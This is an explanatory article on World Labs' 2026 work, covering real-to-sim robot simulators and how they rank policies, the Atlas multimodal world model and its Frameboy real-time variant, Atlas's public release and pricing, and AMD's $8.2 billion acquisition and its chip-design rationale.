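Here p is the colour value in the simulation, and f₀, f₁ and f₂ are chosen to match the result as closely as possible to the real camera's value. Without this correction, the policy pushed the T-shaped block differently, even though the physics was the same.

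#### Assigning mass, friction and joints

Because a scan doesn't measure how an object bends, the researchers filmed a person handling the toy and the rope, and modeled each as small masses connected by springs. Software adjusted the springs' stiffness until the simulated object moved like the one in the video. For the rigid block, they made the springs so stiff that it kept its shape. The simulated gripper held objects by friction alone, whereas many simulators attach an object to the gripper once the fingers close.

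When the stiffness was wrong, the rope missed the clip and the sloth's limbs stuck out of the box. Furniture adds another source of error because someone has to specify its joints. If a cupboard door's hinge is a few centimetres out of place, the handle moves along the wrong arc and slips out of the gripper.

Zhang and colleagues tested the physics separately from the images by replaying a real robot's commands in the simulator. The simulator produced the same outcome, success or failure, in 79% of the toy-packing trials, 87% of the rope trials and 91% of the block trials. In toy packing, it showed 37 successes where the real robot had failed and 25 failures where it had succeeded. With the block, it showed one false success and 17 false failures. The researchers suspected that simplified contact or friction caused the toy-packing errors, and that slightly wrong friction or starting positions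 caused the block errors.

#### Training or testing a policy

Once the copy works, World Labs varies its appearance, clutter, physics, camera position and arrangement of objects, turning one real task into thousands of versions. If these variations don't include the real conditions, the policy does well in simulation and badly on the robot. The policy can also learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as an unrealistically sticky gripper.

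Casado raised a related objection from the roboticist Sergey Levine, who holds that simulations always eventually deviate from reality and that real data is essential. Yunzhu Li replied that using simulation doesn't contradict using real data. SceniX collects both, and Yunzhu Li expects learned models to replace more of the hand-written physics as real data accumulates, which partly concedes Levine's point.

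Earlier in the conversation, Yunzhu Li argued that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Four-legged robots trained in simulation can walk through snow and bushes that no simulator reproduces precisely, because they have practised under many different conditions. The comparison with threading a rope is imperfect, since a walking robot mostly has to stay upright, while a threading robot has to get the rope into one narrow slot.

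#### Running it on the real robot

The last step exposes whatever the simulation left out. A delay between camera and motor can make the arm overshoot, and a camera knocked out of position can make every grasp miss in the same direction. Developers can measure the difference, correct the simulation and repeat the process. If they only adjust the policy until it works on one robot, the simulator will still be wrong when they use it for the next.

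### World Labs' experiments

A week after announcing the purchase, World Labs published results for the whole process in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The company trained policies only on simulated data and ran them on several types of robot. The tasks included packing boxes, winding cable and moving test tubes. Winding cable is particularly demanding because the cable changes shape with every movement.

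For box packing, World Labs used ALOHA, a research robot with two arms. It sent the same sequence of movements to the real robot and the simulated one, without letting either correct its movements, and showed that the boxes moved in closely matching ways. This tests the simulated physics more strictly than an ordinary run, in which a policy can use observations of the box to compensate for small errors. But it is a single demonstration that the company selected.

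World Labs also reported five continuous one-hour runs on four types of robot. It doesn't claim that box packing ran for an hour, although the September article on 虎嗅网 summarises the results as if it had. The company writes that its robots can operate reliably "for hours", which goes somewhat beyond one-hour runs.

An hour is much longer than a typical demonstration video, but the success rate can't be calculated without a count of attempts and failures. If moving a test tube takes 30 seconds, the robot could make 120 attempts in an hour. If every failure stopped the robot, a policy with a 98% success rate would have only a 9% chance of lasting the hour, while one with a 99.9% success rate would have an 89% chance. If the robot can try again after a missed grasp, even a much worse policy could keep running.

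The experiment with the clearest design tested the simulator. The robot had to hand a cube from one gripper to the other, and World Labs compared several checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved at different points in training. It ran each checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. World Labs charted the success rates but didn't state them in the text.

For a checkpoint that succeeds about half the time, 2,000 simulated trials give the success rate to within about 2 percentage points, and 100 real trials give it to within about 10 (with 95% confidence). The real trials therefore limit the precision of the comparison, although 100 per checkpoint is a lot for the field. Zhang and colleagues used 16 to 27. A cube is also rigid and has a simple shape, so good results with it don't show that the simulator would be as accurate for cable.

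### Ranking policies in the right order

World Labs judges a simulator mainly by whether it ranks robot policies in the same order as real-world tests do. The article on 虎嗅网 compares this to the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, which helped them choose between wing shapes before they built a full-sized aircraft. Similarly, a developer with ten checkpoints and time to test only two on a real robot could use a reliable ranking to choose which two.

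Suppose four policies have these success rates in reality and in two simulators:

| | Reality | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 55% | 78% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Policy 3 | 50% | 30% | 62% |
| Policy 4 | 30% | 10% | 31% |
| Average error | | 21.25 points | 6.25 points |

Simulator B's estimates are much closer to the real values, but it wrongly ranks policy 3 above policy 2. Simulator A underestimates how often each of the four policies works but ranks them correctly. A is therefore better for choosing between policies 2 and 3, but its estimate of how often policy 1 works would badly mislead a developer.

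Researchers use two measures for this. The Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely the simulated and real rates follow a rising straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It is 0.997 for A and 0.90 for B, so a correlation of 0.90 can still hide a mistake in the ranking. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation, counts such mistakes directly:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j v_{ij}$$

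N is the number of policies, and v_ij is the difference between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. A scores 0. In B, the two policies in the wrong order have real rates that differ by 0.10, so the score is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. Swapping policies 1 and 4 would raise the score much more, which makes sense because a developer would lose more by choosing wrongly between them.

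The real-world ranking is itself an estimate from a limited number of trials. If the developer gave policies 2 and 3 only 20 real trials each, the worse one would come out ahead about 20% of the time. With 100 trials each, this would happen about 7% of the time. Some of a simulator's apparent ranking mistakes may therefore be errors in the real-world test.

Zhang and colleagues used both measures to find out which parts of their simulator mattered. They tested four types of policy, all trained only on real demonstrations, at several checkpoints. They also compared their simulator with Nvidia's IsaacLab, in which they couldn't simulate the plush toy stably. The table gives the correlation, with the rank violation in brackets:

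| | Toy packing | Rope | T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 0.944 (0.076) | 0.901 (0.174) | 0.915 (0.108) |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 (0.200) | 0.714 (0.343) | 0.529 (0.354) |
| With less accurate physics | 0.694 (0.241) | 0.832 (0.248) | 0.905 (0.100) |
| IsaacLab | not tested | 0.237 (0.270) | 0.649 (0.196) |

For the rope and the block, wrong colours did more damage than less accurate physics. Wrong friction hardly affected the ranking for the block, perhaps because it made the task harder or easier for all the policies about equally. A lower rank violation does not always mean a better simulation. For the rope, IsaacLab had a very poor correlation but a lower rank violation than the simulator without colour correction. The researchers explain that nearly all the policies did badly in IsaacLab, which left few opportunities to rank them wrongly.

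One policy's success at toy packing peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had fallen considerably by 7,000, both in the full simulator and on the real robot. A developer could have used the simulator to pick the 5,000-round checkpoint.

### What a correct ranking leaves open

Even a perfect ranking of the four policies wouldn't show whether the best one is fit for use. Policy 1 in the example fails one time in five, which would be unacceptable for moving blood samples.

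A success rate also treats all failures alike. A robot that stops when it can't find a test tube and one that crushes the tube both score zero for that attempt. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise stops may be safer than one that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise breaks glass.

Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes far more trials than producing a ranking. If a robot completes n trials without an accident, the developer can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a robot breaks fewer than one test tube in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a breakage. A simulator can run that many, but it can't reveal breakages if its tubes can't break, or collisions with people if no simulated people reach into the robot's path.

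The ranking can also become less reliable as developers use it. A simulator that correctly ranks policies trained on real data may misrank policies trained in the simulator itself, since some will have learned to exploit its flaws. Choosing the highest-scoring of hundreds of checkpoints makes this worse, because the top score is likely to be an overestimate. Developers can guard against this by regularly testing a few policies on real robots, including some that scored badly in simulation.

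### Other simulated tests of robots

World Labs presents its results as the first to show both that policies trained entirely in simulation work directly on varied robots and tasks, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better. Other groups have reported very similar results. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* turns a video of a real scene into a simulation by erasing the movable objects from the background, generating a 3D model of each one and adding physical properties. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its simulated tests had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results and a rank violation of 0.018. Policies trained in its simulations also worked on real robots without further training. Training on varied objects, scenes and tasks raised their average success rates by 17%, 21% and 40% respectively.

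In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also converted real scenes into simulations, and compared four robot models using more than 7,000 pairwise preference judgements. They work at universities and weren't testing their own product, so they are more independent than most. Preferences, like rankings, show which robot did better but not whether either did well enough.

Some developers have replaced the physics simulator with a model that learned from video. *WorldGym* (2025) argues for this approach because, it says, hand-written simulators struggle with complex interactions such as handling soft objects. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, Runway reports that its learned model ranked eight policies with a correlation of 0.95 and a rank violation of 0.033, based on more than 16,000 human evaluations. Its few mistakes were swaps between policies of similar quality. Runway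 tested only one type of robot arm on tabletop tasks and acknowledges that it measured ranking, not absolute success.

These scores can't show which simulator is best, because the tasks and policies differ. Policies with real success rates of 90, 50 and 10% are easy to rank, but four policies between 60 and 65% are very hard to rank. Most of the results also come from organisations testing their own simulators.

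In *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics*, the robotics company Genesis AI describes spending a year getting its simulator to match reality, adjusting everything from the physics and images to the robot's controls. Its evaluations now run about 100 times faster than before.

Runway's model ranked policies about as well as the simulators built on explicit 3D scenes, which weakens part of World Labs' argument. A developer who only wants to choose between policies for a tabletop arm may not need a 3D scene. Yunzhu Li's objection to many video models is that an object can disappear when a robot pushes it, so the robot learns the wrong lesson. That is a serious problem for training, and possibly for long tasks.

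## Atlas, the model released from September to November 2026

World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September 2026, five weeks after it published its robot results. Atlas can produce either a finished 3D scene, as Marble does, or pictures without any 3D data, as the frame-by-frame model RTFM did. World Labs' launch post, *Atlas* (2026), describes it as an "omni model" that the company trained from scratch to work with text, images, video and 3D.

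At first only selected partners could use Atlas, and World Labs published neither a price nor a research paper. It published prices with the public release on 12 November. It described the technical details in a report and summarised them in a post dated 8 December, also called *Atlas* (2026).

### How Atlas produces the next view

World Labs calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". RTFM was an autoregressive diffusion transformer too, so the new word is "multimodal". Atlas works with text, images, camera poses and depth maps, and treats a video as a series of images. It puts the user's input into a sequence and then continues the sequence one item at a time. The kind of sequence determines the task:

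| Task | What the user supplies | What Atlas adds |
|---|---|---|
| Make a picture | text | an image |
| Show a room from a new angle | images with camera poses, then a new pose | the image from the new pose |
| Measure a room | images with camera poses | a depth map for each image |
| Decorate a bare layout | depth maps with camera poses | matching images |

Atlas uses camera poses to relate the images in a sequence to one another. 虎嗅网 gives the example of someone who photographs a sofa from the living-room door and again from the window. The sofa has a different size and shape in each picture, and a coffee table hides half of it, but the photographer knows it is the same sofa because they know how far they walked and turned. Atlas gets this information as a camera pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for direction. All the poses use the same coordinate system, and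 World Labs calls the resulting collection of placed images a spatial context.

Ordinary camera geometry shows why this helps. If a lamp stands X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead, it appears u pixels to the right of the picture's centre:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the lamp is one metre to the right and four metres ahead, it appears 250 pixels from the centre. If the camera moves forward two metres, the lamp should appear 500 pixels from the centre. Atlas learns such relationships from its training data. A pose specifies exactly which view the user wants, whereas "move slowly forward" leaves the distance open.

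In a Hacker News discussion started by johnsutor (2026), a World Labs co-founder named this as one of the biggest differences between Atlas and Google's Genie 3. Genie 3 receives keyboard commands and has to learn how each one changes the view. Its users can shape the world only through the starting image and a text prompt, while Atlas users can also place pictures at chosen points in space. The co-founder added that Genie 3 has "no 3D whatsoever", which is true at least of its inputs and outputs.

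Atlas generates each image by diffusion. It uses a version called rectified flow, which mixes a training image x with random noise ε in different proportions:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to estimate the noise minus the image, ε − x. Suppose one of the numbers that describe an image should be 0.8 but starts at −0.4 in the noise. With perfect estimates, four equal steps would take it through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8. In practice the early estimates are poor, because many different images are still possible, so the network makes a new estimate at each step. Using fewer steps saves time but usually reduces quality. Atlas predicts depth in a single step, perhaps because the images leave far fewer possible answers.

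Atlas can use all the earlier frames when it generates a new one, whether the user supplied them or Atlas made them. Diffusion forcing, an earlier method, trains a network to remove noise from each frame using noisy versions of the previous frames, even though those frames are already clean when the network runs. World Labs instead gives Atlas clean copies of the earlier frames during training, so that training matches use.

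The final model has 14 billion parameters and trains on sequences of up to 128 views at 1,280 × 720 pixels. World Labs also developed a way to encode poses for any type of camera, and "scale anchors" that determine the size of the scene in a single picture.

### Explicit 3D as an option

Atlas can keep a scene consistent without building a 3D model of it. In the Hacker News discussion, the co-founder corrected a user who thought World Labs was betting on explicit 3D, explaining that many of the launch videos were generated frames with no 3D scene underneath. The technical report argues that "views are all you need for world modeling" and that developers can recover explicit 3D from the views when they need it.

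This is a considerable change for World Labs, which in June blamed the inconsistencies in renderers' worlds on the lack of explicit 3D structure. In its new approach, a set of images with known poses serves much of the purpose that stored coordinates did before. Images are also far more plentiful than 3D scans, so training data is easier to collect.

When a customer needs 3D data, Atlas predicts the depth of every pixel in each frame and uses the camera formula in reverse to calculate the pixel's position in 3D space. For example, if a point appears 250 pixels to the right of the centre and its depth is four metres, it is one metre to the right in the scene. Doing this for every pixel in every frame produces a point cloud. Atlas then fills the remaining gaps and turns the points into Gaussian splats. Marble uses the same format, according to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World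 Model, Atlas*.

Atlas-3D, the version that does this, gets extra training on smaller sets of depth data. World Labs reports that the earlier training on ordinary images and videos improves its 3D predictions, which supports the view that a network can learn much about space from flat pictures.

### Video with a planned camera path

Atlas can turn one or more images into a video of up to a minute at 1440p, a resolution between full HD and 4K. The user plans the camera's path and can place reference images along it. If two of these images show unrelated rooms, Atlas generates a doorway or hallway to connect them. World Labs made its one-minute demonstration this way from seven unrelated images, according to the co-founder.

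This gives a film-maker much more control than a text prompt does. The images set what the camera should show at certain places, and Atlas generates what lies between them. But the demonstration also relied on a good deal of human planning, so it doesn't show how well Atlas would keep a minute of video coherent from a single picture.

In the discussion, one user saw dominoes appear and vanish in a clip of them falling, and another noticed that a drum set and a vending machine looked like flat cut-outs that a visitor couldn't walk around. A third said that time seemed to stand still whenever the camera moved. The co-founder pointed to moving cars and gentle waves in two of the videos, but agreed that World Labs needed to improve motion.

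### A garden, a cottage and a house

World Labs demonstrated reconstruction with photographs of a garden, a cottage beside it and a larger house, all taken from the ground. It asked Atlas for an aerial view and added the photographs one at a time:

| Photographs supplied | Garden | Cottage | Main house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | observed | guessed | guessed |
| Garden and cottage | observed | observed | guessed |
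| Garden, cottage and house | observed | observed | observed |

With only the first photograph, Atlas reproduced the garden and made up plausible surroundings. Adding the second photograph replaced the invented cottage with the real one, but the house to the left was still a guess until the third photograph showed it. World Labs says Atlas invents less of a scene as it is given more photographs.

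The company's description of the final scene as entirely accurate can't be literally true of every surface. A photograph from the ground may show the front of a roof but not the far slope, while an aerial view includes both. Atlas would have generated the far slope without an image of it, though the result may look right because most roofs are roughly symmetrical.

According to World Labs, two or three images are typically enough for a faithful result, and Atlas can use more than a hundred. In a larger test, the company gave it between two and 25 ground-level pictures of Stanford's Main Quad and generated flights high above the campus. Photographs of a real place have to overlap so that software can work out their camera poses. In the garden example, the first two pictures would both need to show, say, the same corner of the cottage.

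Whether guessing is acceptable depends on the customer. 虎嗅网 contrasts Atlas with Funes World, a project that photographs buildings to keep a record of them and has published more than 2,100 models. For an archive like this, a gap in a wall is better than an invented window. Atlas has a mode for such cases that estimates the depth of the pixels in the input and adds nothing the cameras didn't see. Given only the first garden photograph, this mode would reproduce the garden's visible surfaces and leave the rest blank.

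The mixed result is riskier when viewers can't tell which areas are guessed. One Hacker News user worried that police or prosecutors could show jurors a convincing but partly fabricated reconstruction of a crime scene. Colouring the guessed areas differently would reduce this danger, and the depth-only mode would provide most of the information needed to do this.

### Freezing and reframing events

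Atlas can also reframe a video after it has been filmed. World Labs filmed people with three to five phones and action cameras on tripods and clamps, then used Atlas to freeze a moment and move a virtual camera around it. Film-makers call this effect "bullet time" and usually need a large ring of cameras to produce it.

Atlas reconstructs the frozen moment much as it does the garden. Three phones that record a jumping person at the same instant capture the body in one position from three angles, and Atlas fills in the parts that none of them recorded. World Labs lets each image have a time as well as a camera pose, which keeps different instants separate.

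World Labs applied the same ability to robots. It filmed two large spaces with a phone, gave Atlas 24 frames from each, and had it generate the colour and depth images a robot's cameras would record along various routes. For tasks like handling objects, the company says only that Atlas "aids in" building a simulation. 虎嗅网 says complex materials, fluids and cloth remain unsolved for the whole industry.

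The launch post calls Atlas a "world simulator", but the co-founder placed it "somewhere between renderer and simulator" the same day. The co-founder's description fits better. Atlas can show a robot what a corridor would look like three metres further on, and its depth maps can give the distance to the wall, but neither ability gives the robot the weight of a door.

### Pictures and panoramas

Atlas also makes ordinary images and 360-degree panoramas from text. World Labs says the model can follow complicated prompts, draw legible writing and work in many styles. The company published no scores for these abilities and called image generation a secondary purpose.

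The panoramas may matter more to the company's products than the ordinary pictures, because Marble starts every world with a panorama and then converts it to 3D. A single model could now handle both stages, and World Labs plans to use Atlas in future versions of Marble.

### The launch benchmarks

World Labs tested two of these abilities against other companies' models. For camera control, it gave each model one image and a path of one to three movements, such as a pan followed by a sideways shift. Outside raters watched pairs of videos and chose the one that followed the path better.

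| Rival | Raters who preferred Atlas |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% |
| FLUX 3 | 93% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% |

Atlas outperformed the other models by a wide margin, and its lead grew as the camera paths became more complicated. However, Atlas received each path as exact camera poses, while the other models received a description in words because they don't accept poses. A prompt such as "pan left" doesn't specify how far to turn. World Labs acknowledged that better prompts might have improved some of the other models' results.

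The test therefore shows the advantage of accepting camera poses, which is useful to a director with a particular shot in mind. The raters judged only the camera movement, so the test doesn't show that Atlas makes better-looking videos. Readers can't calculate how uncertain the percentages are because the launch post leaves out the number of raters and trials.

The second test measured 3D reconstruction from a few images with known poses. Each model had to predict a 3D point for every pixel. The score is the average distance between the predicted and true points, relative to how far away they are. At an error of 2.5%, a point four metres away would be about 10 centimetres out of place.

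World Labs compared Atlas with five recent open-source models built specifically for this task, on seven public sets of scenes. The third column below shows the rival with the lowest average error, and the last column shows the rival with the lowest error on each set.

| Test set | Atlas | Best rival on average | Best rival on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | 0.86% | 1.11% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D | 0.93% | 1.87% | 1.14% |
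| KITTI | 6.00% | 6.02% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD | 0.65% | 1.33% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes | 3.78% | 3.93% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples | 4.24% | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet | 1.24% | 1.57% | 1.57% |
| Average | 2.53% | 2.87% | 2.67% |

Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven sets, though its lead was negligible on KITTI, which consists of street scenes filmed from a car. One rival beat it on Tanks and Temples. Atlas's average error was 12% lower than that of the best single rival, and about 5% lower than the average from using the best rival for each set.

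That is still an impressive result for a general model, since the specialists can't also generate videos. But World Labs ran the test itself, including the rivals' models. Every model was tested under the same conditions, though World Labs chose those conditions. The test also supplied correct camera poses. A customer with a handful of phone pictures usually has to estimate the poses first, and any mistake would add to the error.

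Contamination is another possible problem. Researchers have used these public test sets for years, so some of the scenes could easily end up in a large training set. A model may reconstruct a room better if that room was in its training data. World Labs described its training data only as a "large diverse corpus" and didn't say in the launch post whether it had removed the test scenes. The rivals may have had the same advantage, so contamination could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

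The December post claims that Atlas wins in "nearly every setting" when generating new views from few or many images. World Labs plans to release the code and the trained model in early 2027. Outsiders could then repeat the tests with photographs of places that can't be in Atlas's training data, which would address most of these objections.

### Frameboy

Generating a video with Atlas can take tens of seconds or even minutes, and a user who then wants to move the camera slightly to the left has to wait again. *Frameboy* (2026) describes a faster variant, which World Labs released as a research preview on 5 November. Cloud computers generate up to 15 frames per second and stream them to the user's browser while the user steers the camera.

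Before Frameboy starts, Atlas generates a set of views from a single picture to determine what the rest of the place looks like. Frameboy then uses all of these views as its spatial context. For real landmarks, World Labs supplied photographs from several angles. The public demonstration offered a fixed list of scenes, while users of Viewfinder, a web application then in closed testing, could build and explore scenes from their own pictures.

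The demonstration resembles RTFM, which World Labs released a year earlier. The company says Atlas is much larger and was trained on "orders of magnitude more data". RTFM mainly filled in the views between existing pictures, whereas Atlas can start from one image or a line of text.

Frameboy runs at 15 frames per second, which leaves about 67 milliseconds to generate each one. At that rate, it produces 128 frames, the number of views in the full model's training sequences, in less than nine seconds. A long session therefore requires selecting which earlier views to use. The project lead said in the Hacker News discussion that Atlas can manage its context as RTFM did, by retrieving images according to their position.

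In September, a Hacker News user suggested that a fast enough Atlas would make Gaussian splats unnecessary. Frameboy is fast enough for users to explore a scene, but World Labs admits that it needs a powerful server and is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods". Like RTFM, Frameboy uses server time for as long as someone keeps looking around. It suits a director who tries 20 camera angles and keeps one far better than a public website with thousands of visitors.

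### The public release

World Labs opened Atlas to everyone on 12 November, with web applications and an interface for developers. New users received 10,000 free credits. A tester for the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 was able to register with a Chinese phone number but advised users to select the United States or Canada as their region.

The release included four tools:

- Viewfinder turns up to 64 images into a scene, in which the user can choose new views, plan camera paths and export video or splats.
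- Chisel builds a scene from a rough 3D layout.
- Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene and adds shadows.
- Splat to mesh converts splats into a textured surface for game engines.

The last tool addresses a September complaint from a Hacker News user, who called Atlas "completely useless" for planning game levels because players can't collide with splats.

Chisel has changed the most since it was an experimental part of Marble, when users had to arrange the boxes themselves or import a model. An AI agent now does much of this work. The tester uploaded a notebook-style drawing of small houses, a tree and a winding path. Chisel made a reference picture, and the agent then built a plain 3D model, added windows, doors and signs, and fixed parts that floated or overlapped. It also chose camera positions with a clear view and suggested several combinations of weather and time of day. Atlas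 produced the finished images from this model.

The agent uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from World Labs' rival Google, to plan where the walls go, and Atlas to draw them. Li had described language models as poor at spatial tasks a year earlier, so this is a sign of how much they have improved. It also suggests that Atlas is stronger at appearance and viewpoint than at planning a layout from a request.

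The tester listed these prices:

| Item | Credits | What 10,000 free credits buy |
|---|---|---|
| One image in Viewfinder | 50 | 200 images |
| One set of finished images in Chisel | 160 | 62 sets |
| One complete splat scene | 5,000 | 2 scenes |
| The Chisel agent, per million output tokens | 10,000 | 1 million tokens |

If a credit costs the same as it did for Marble's developers, a complete splat scene from Atlas costs $4, while Marble converts a panorama into a 3D world for $1.20. A customer who needs a simple background may therefore have little reason to switch, but Atlas can reconstruct a real building from 30 photographs, which Marble doesn't do well.

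Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who backed World Labs from the start, called the release the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. His praise is not independent, given the investment, and the December post also lists a Martin Casado among the interns who contributed to Atlas.

### Does more computing make it better?

World Labs says that Atlas improves with more training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. The company trained a series of increasingly large models, found that each new level of compute "unlocked new model capabilities", and expects the trend to continue. The claim is plausible, since language models and video generators have improved in the same way, but the launch post gives no compute figures and no chart of results for the smaller models.

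The 14 billion parameters aren't enough to work out the total. A common rule of thumb for transformers is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the number of calculations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. For a model of this size, each trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. The rule comes from language models, and World Labs' training method needs extra work for the clean copies of each frame, so the real figure per token would probably be higher. Without the number of tokens, the total could be almost anything.

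The rate of improvement matters as much as its direction. Suppose Atlas's reconstruction error falls in proportion to a power of the compute:

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-b}$$

If b is 0.3, ten times as much compute cuts the error in half. If b is 0.1, the same increase cuts the error by only about 21%, and halving it takes roughly 1,000 times as much compute. World Labs' statement would be true in both cases, but progress would be extremely expensive in the second. The planned release of the final model won't be enough to estimate b, which also requires results from the smaller models and the compute used for each.

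## AMD's purchase of World Labs, September to November 2026

World Labs agreed to sell itself to AMD on 28 September 2026, four weeks after announcing Atlas. It planned to keep improving the model with more training compute, which was going to be expensive, and Li named the need for computing power as one reason for the sale.

### The terms

AMD agreed to pay about $8.2 billion, entirely in its own shares. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, reported that the deal still needed regulatory approval and AMD expected to close it by the end of the year. It closed on 13 November, when AMD issued 14,978,322 shares, according to its SEC filing. In-depth merger reviews usually take many months, so closing in less than seven weeks suggests that regulators found little to object to.

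This was AMD's second-largest acquisition, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*. Deutscher notes that AMD bought Xilinx, a maker of customisable chips, for $50 billion in 2022.

World Labs was still a small purchase for AMD. The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026) put AMD's market value at roughly $1 trillion, so existing shareholders gave up less than 1% of the company. The deal also diluted them much less than it would have earlier in 2026, because AMD's share price had nearly tripled during the year. At the end of February, when the price was about $200, AMD would have needed 41 million shares to pay $8.2 billion, instead of 15 million.

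Dividing $8.2 billion by the number of shares issued gives about $547 a share, but this is only a rough guide to the price the two companies used. AMD already owned part of World Labs and had no reason to issue shares for that stake. Buyers also often turn employees' unvested shares into awards that they pay out later.

Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice-president under Lisa Su. Her co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with her. World Labs had about 70 employees in September, including the robotics group from SceniX, so AMD paid about $117 million per employee. The 2024 valuation was about $50 million per employee.

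### Designing chips and models together

AMD said it bought World Labs mainly because knowing how AI models are changing would help it plan its chips. When the deal closed, Su said AMD had to "optimize compute platforms and models together", according to Evertiq. The World Labs team would continue its own model research and work with AMD's engineers on future hardware, software and systems.

Comparing a world model with a chatbot shows how world models could change chip design. Suppose both models have 14 billion parameters, as Atlas does. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 28 gigabytes. Each time the chip runs either model, it has to read all the parameters from memory and do about two calculations per parameter for each piece of data.

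A language model answering one user processes one new token at a time, while a world model removes noise from a whole frame at once. A frame of 1,280 × 720 pixels contains 3,600 patches if the model divides it into squares 16 pixels wide. The table assumes a chip that can read 8 terabytes and perform 2.5 quadrillion calculations each second.

| | One token of text | One pass over a frame |
|---|---|---|
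| Pieces of data | 1 | 3,600 |
| Calculations | 28 billion | about 100 trillion |
| Time to read the parameters | 3.5 milliseconds | 3.5 milliseconds |
| Time to calculate | 0.01 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds |

The chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Doubling the memory speed would make the chatbot almost twice as fast but would hardly help the world model, which needs faster arithmetic.

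Frameboy, the real-time version of Atlas, has about 67 milliseconds to produce each frame. If it needed four passes to remove the noise, this chip would take 161 milliseconds, about 2.4 times the limit. AMD's engineers could add more arithmetic units or spread the work over several chips with fast connections between them. World Labs' researchers could instead train the model to finish in one pass, which would take 40 milliseconds.

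Chips usually take years to design, so AMD could waste a lot of money on extra arithmetic units for a model that will soon need only a quarter as many passes. Researchers who know which change is coming can help AMD avoid this.

The comparison is simplified. Chips rarely reach their top speed, and chatbot services process many users' tokens together, so one reading of the parameters serves them all. The figures also leave out the work of comparing the new frame with earlier views, which can be considerable.

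Storing those earlier views also takes memory. Atlas trains on sequences of up to 128 views, or 460,800 patches at the size used here. If the stored keys and values for each patch take up 100 kilobytes, the total is 46 gigabytes, more than the parameters occupy. AMD could put more memory on the chip, or World Labs could retrieve fewer views for each frame. AMD (2026) had called memory "a critical constraint" in June, when it bought MEXT, a company that helps data centres use memory more efficiently.

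Another of AMD's purchases takes the joint design of chips and models much further. AMD (2026) announced in August that it was buying Taalas, which makes specialised chips for running finished models. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* explains that Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip's wiring and can turn a model into a chip design in about two months. Such a chip doesn't need to fetch the parameters from memory, but it is tied to one model.

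Building World Labs' models into chips would be risky, because the company has been replacing them every few months. Nothing public suggests that AMD plans to do this with Atlas, but the example shows why a chipmaker would want to know how long a model will stay in use.

It is too early to tell whether the purchase will improve AMD's hardware. Faster software for existing chips could come within months, while a new chip shaped by World Labs' advice is probably years away.

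### Li's account

Li explained the sale in an essay called *To Seek a Newer World*. *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026) quotes her main argument: "without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency. And scale". Li also wrote that Su had been an early investor in World Labs, probably referring to AMD's stake rather than Su's own money.

Li told Bloomberg Television on the day of the announcement that World Labs' ambition had grown along with the company, and The Straits Times reports that this had increased its need for computing power. She expected the merger to speed up a "flywheel" in which better software leads to better hardware and vice versa.

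World Labs gave a similar explanation in its own statement, saying it wanted to expand its research, reach more people and get "closer to the hardware". The two companies came to see a merger as "a natural fit" during their technical partnership.

### Why sell with $1 billion in new money?

World Labs agreed to the sale just over seven months after it announced the $1 billion round. The only direct evidence of why it agreed is the companies' own statements, and the people who made them wanted the deal to look good.

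Their reasons also explain a partnership better than a sale. World Labs could already rent AMD's chips and work with AMD's engineers. But as part of AMD, it can probably learn about unreleased chips earlier and have more influence over their design. AMD can also supply it with chips at the cost of making them.

World Labs probably wasn't about to run out of money. Renting 10,000 data-centre chips around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. Salaries for 70 people, even at an average of $1 million each, would add $70 million a year, so $1 billion would last about four years. World Labs hasn't published its spending, though, and it may have used far more chips than this.

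The $1 billion would look small if World Labs wanted to train much larger models. A leaked draft of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus forecast $518 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure (Hinchliffe, 2026, *With AMD’s $8.2 billion World Labs deal, Lisa Su and Fei-Fei Li*, citing Reuters). World Labs didn't need to match that figure, because Anthropic makes general-purpose models for a much bigger market. But if each major improvement to Atlas takes ten times as much compute as the one before, $1 billion might pay for only one or two.

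Other explanations are plausible, but no public document confirms them. World Labs may have doubted that it could earn enough from Marble to pay for its research, or worried that general-purpose models would soon do the same work. OpenAI and Google were both improving quickly at building or generating 3D scenes. The founders may also have thought AMD's offer too good to refuse while AMD's shares were so highly valued.

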